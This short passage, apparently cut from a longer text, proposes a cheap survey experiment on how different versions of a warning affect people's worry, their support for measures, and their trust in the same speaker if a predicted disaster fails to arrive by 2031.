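Researchers could test this cheaply by showing each version of a warning to several hundred people and measuring how worried they were and what they would support. They could then ask the same people to imagine that 2031 had come without a disaster and say whether they would believe the same speaker's next warning.
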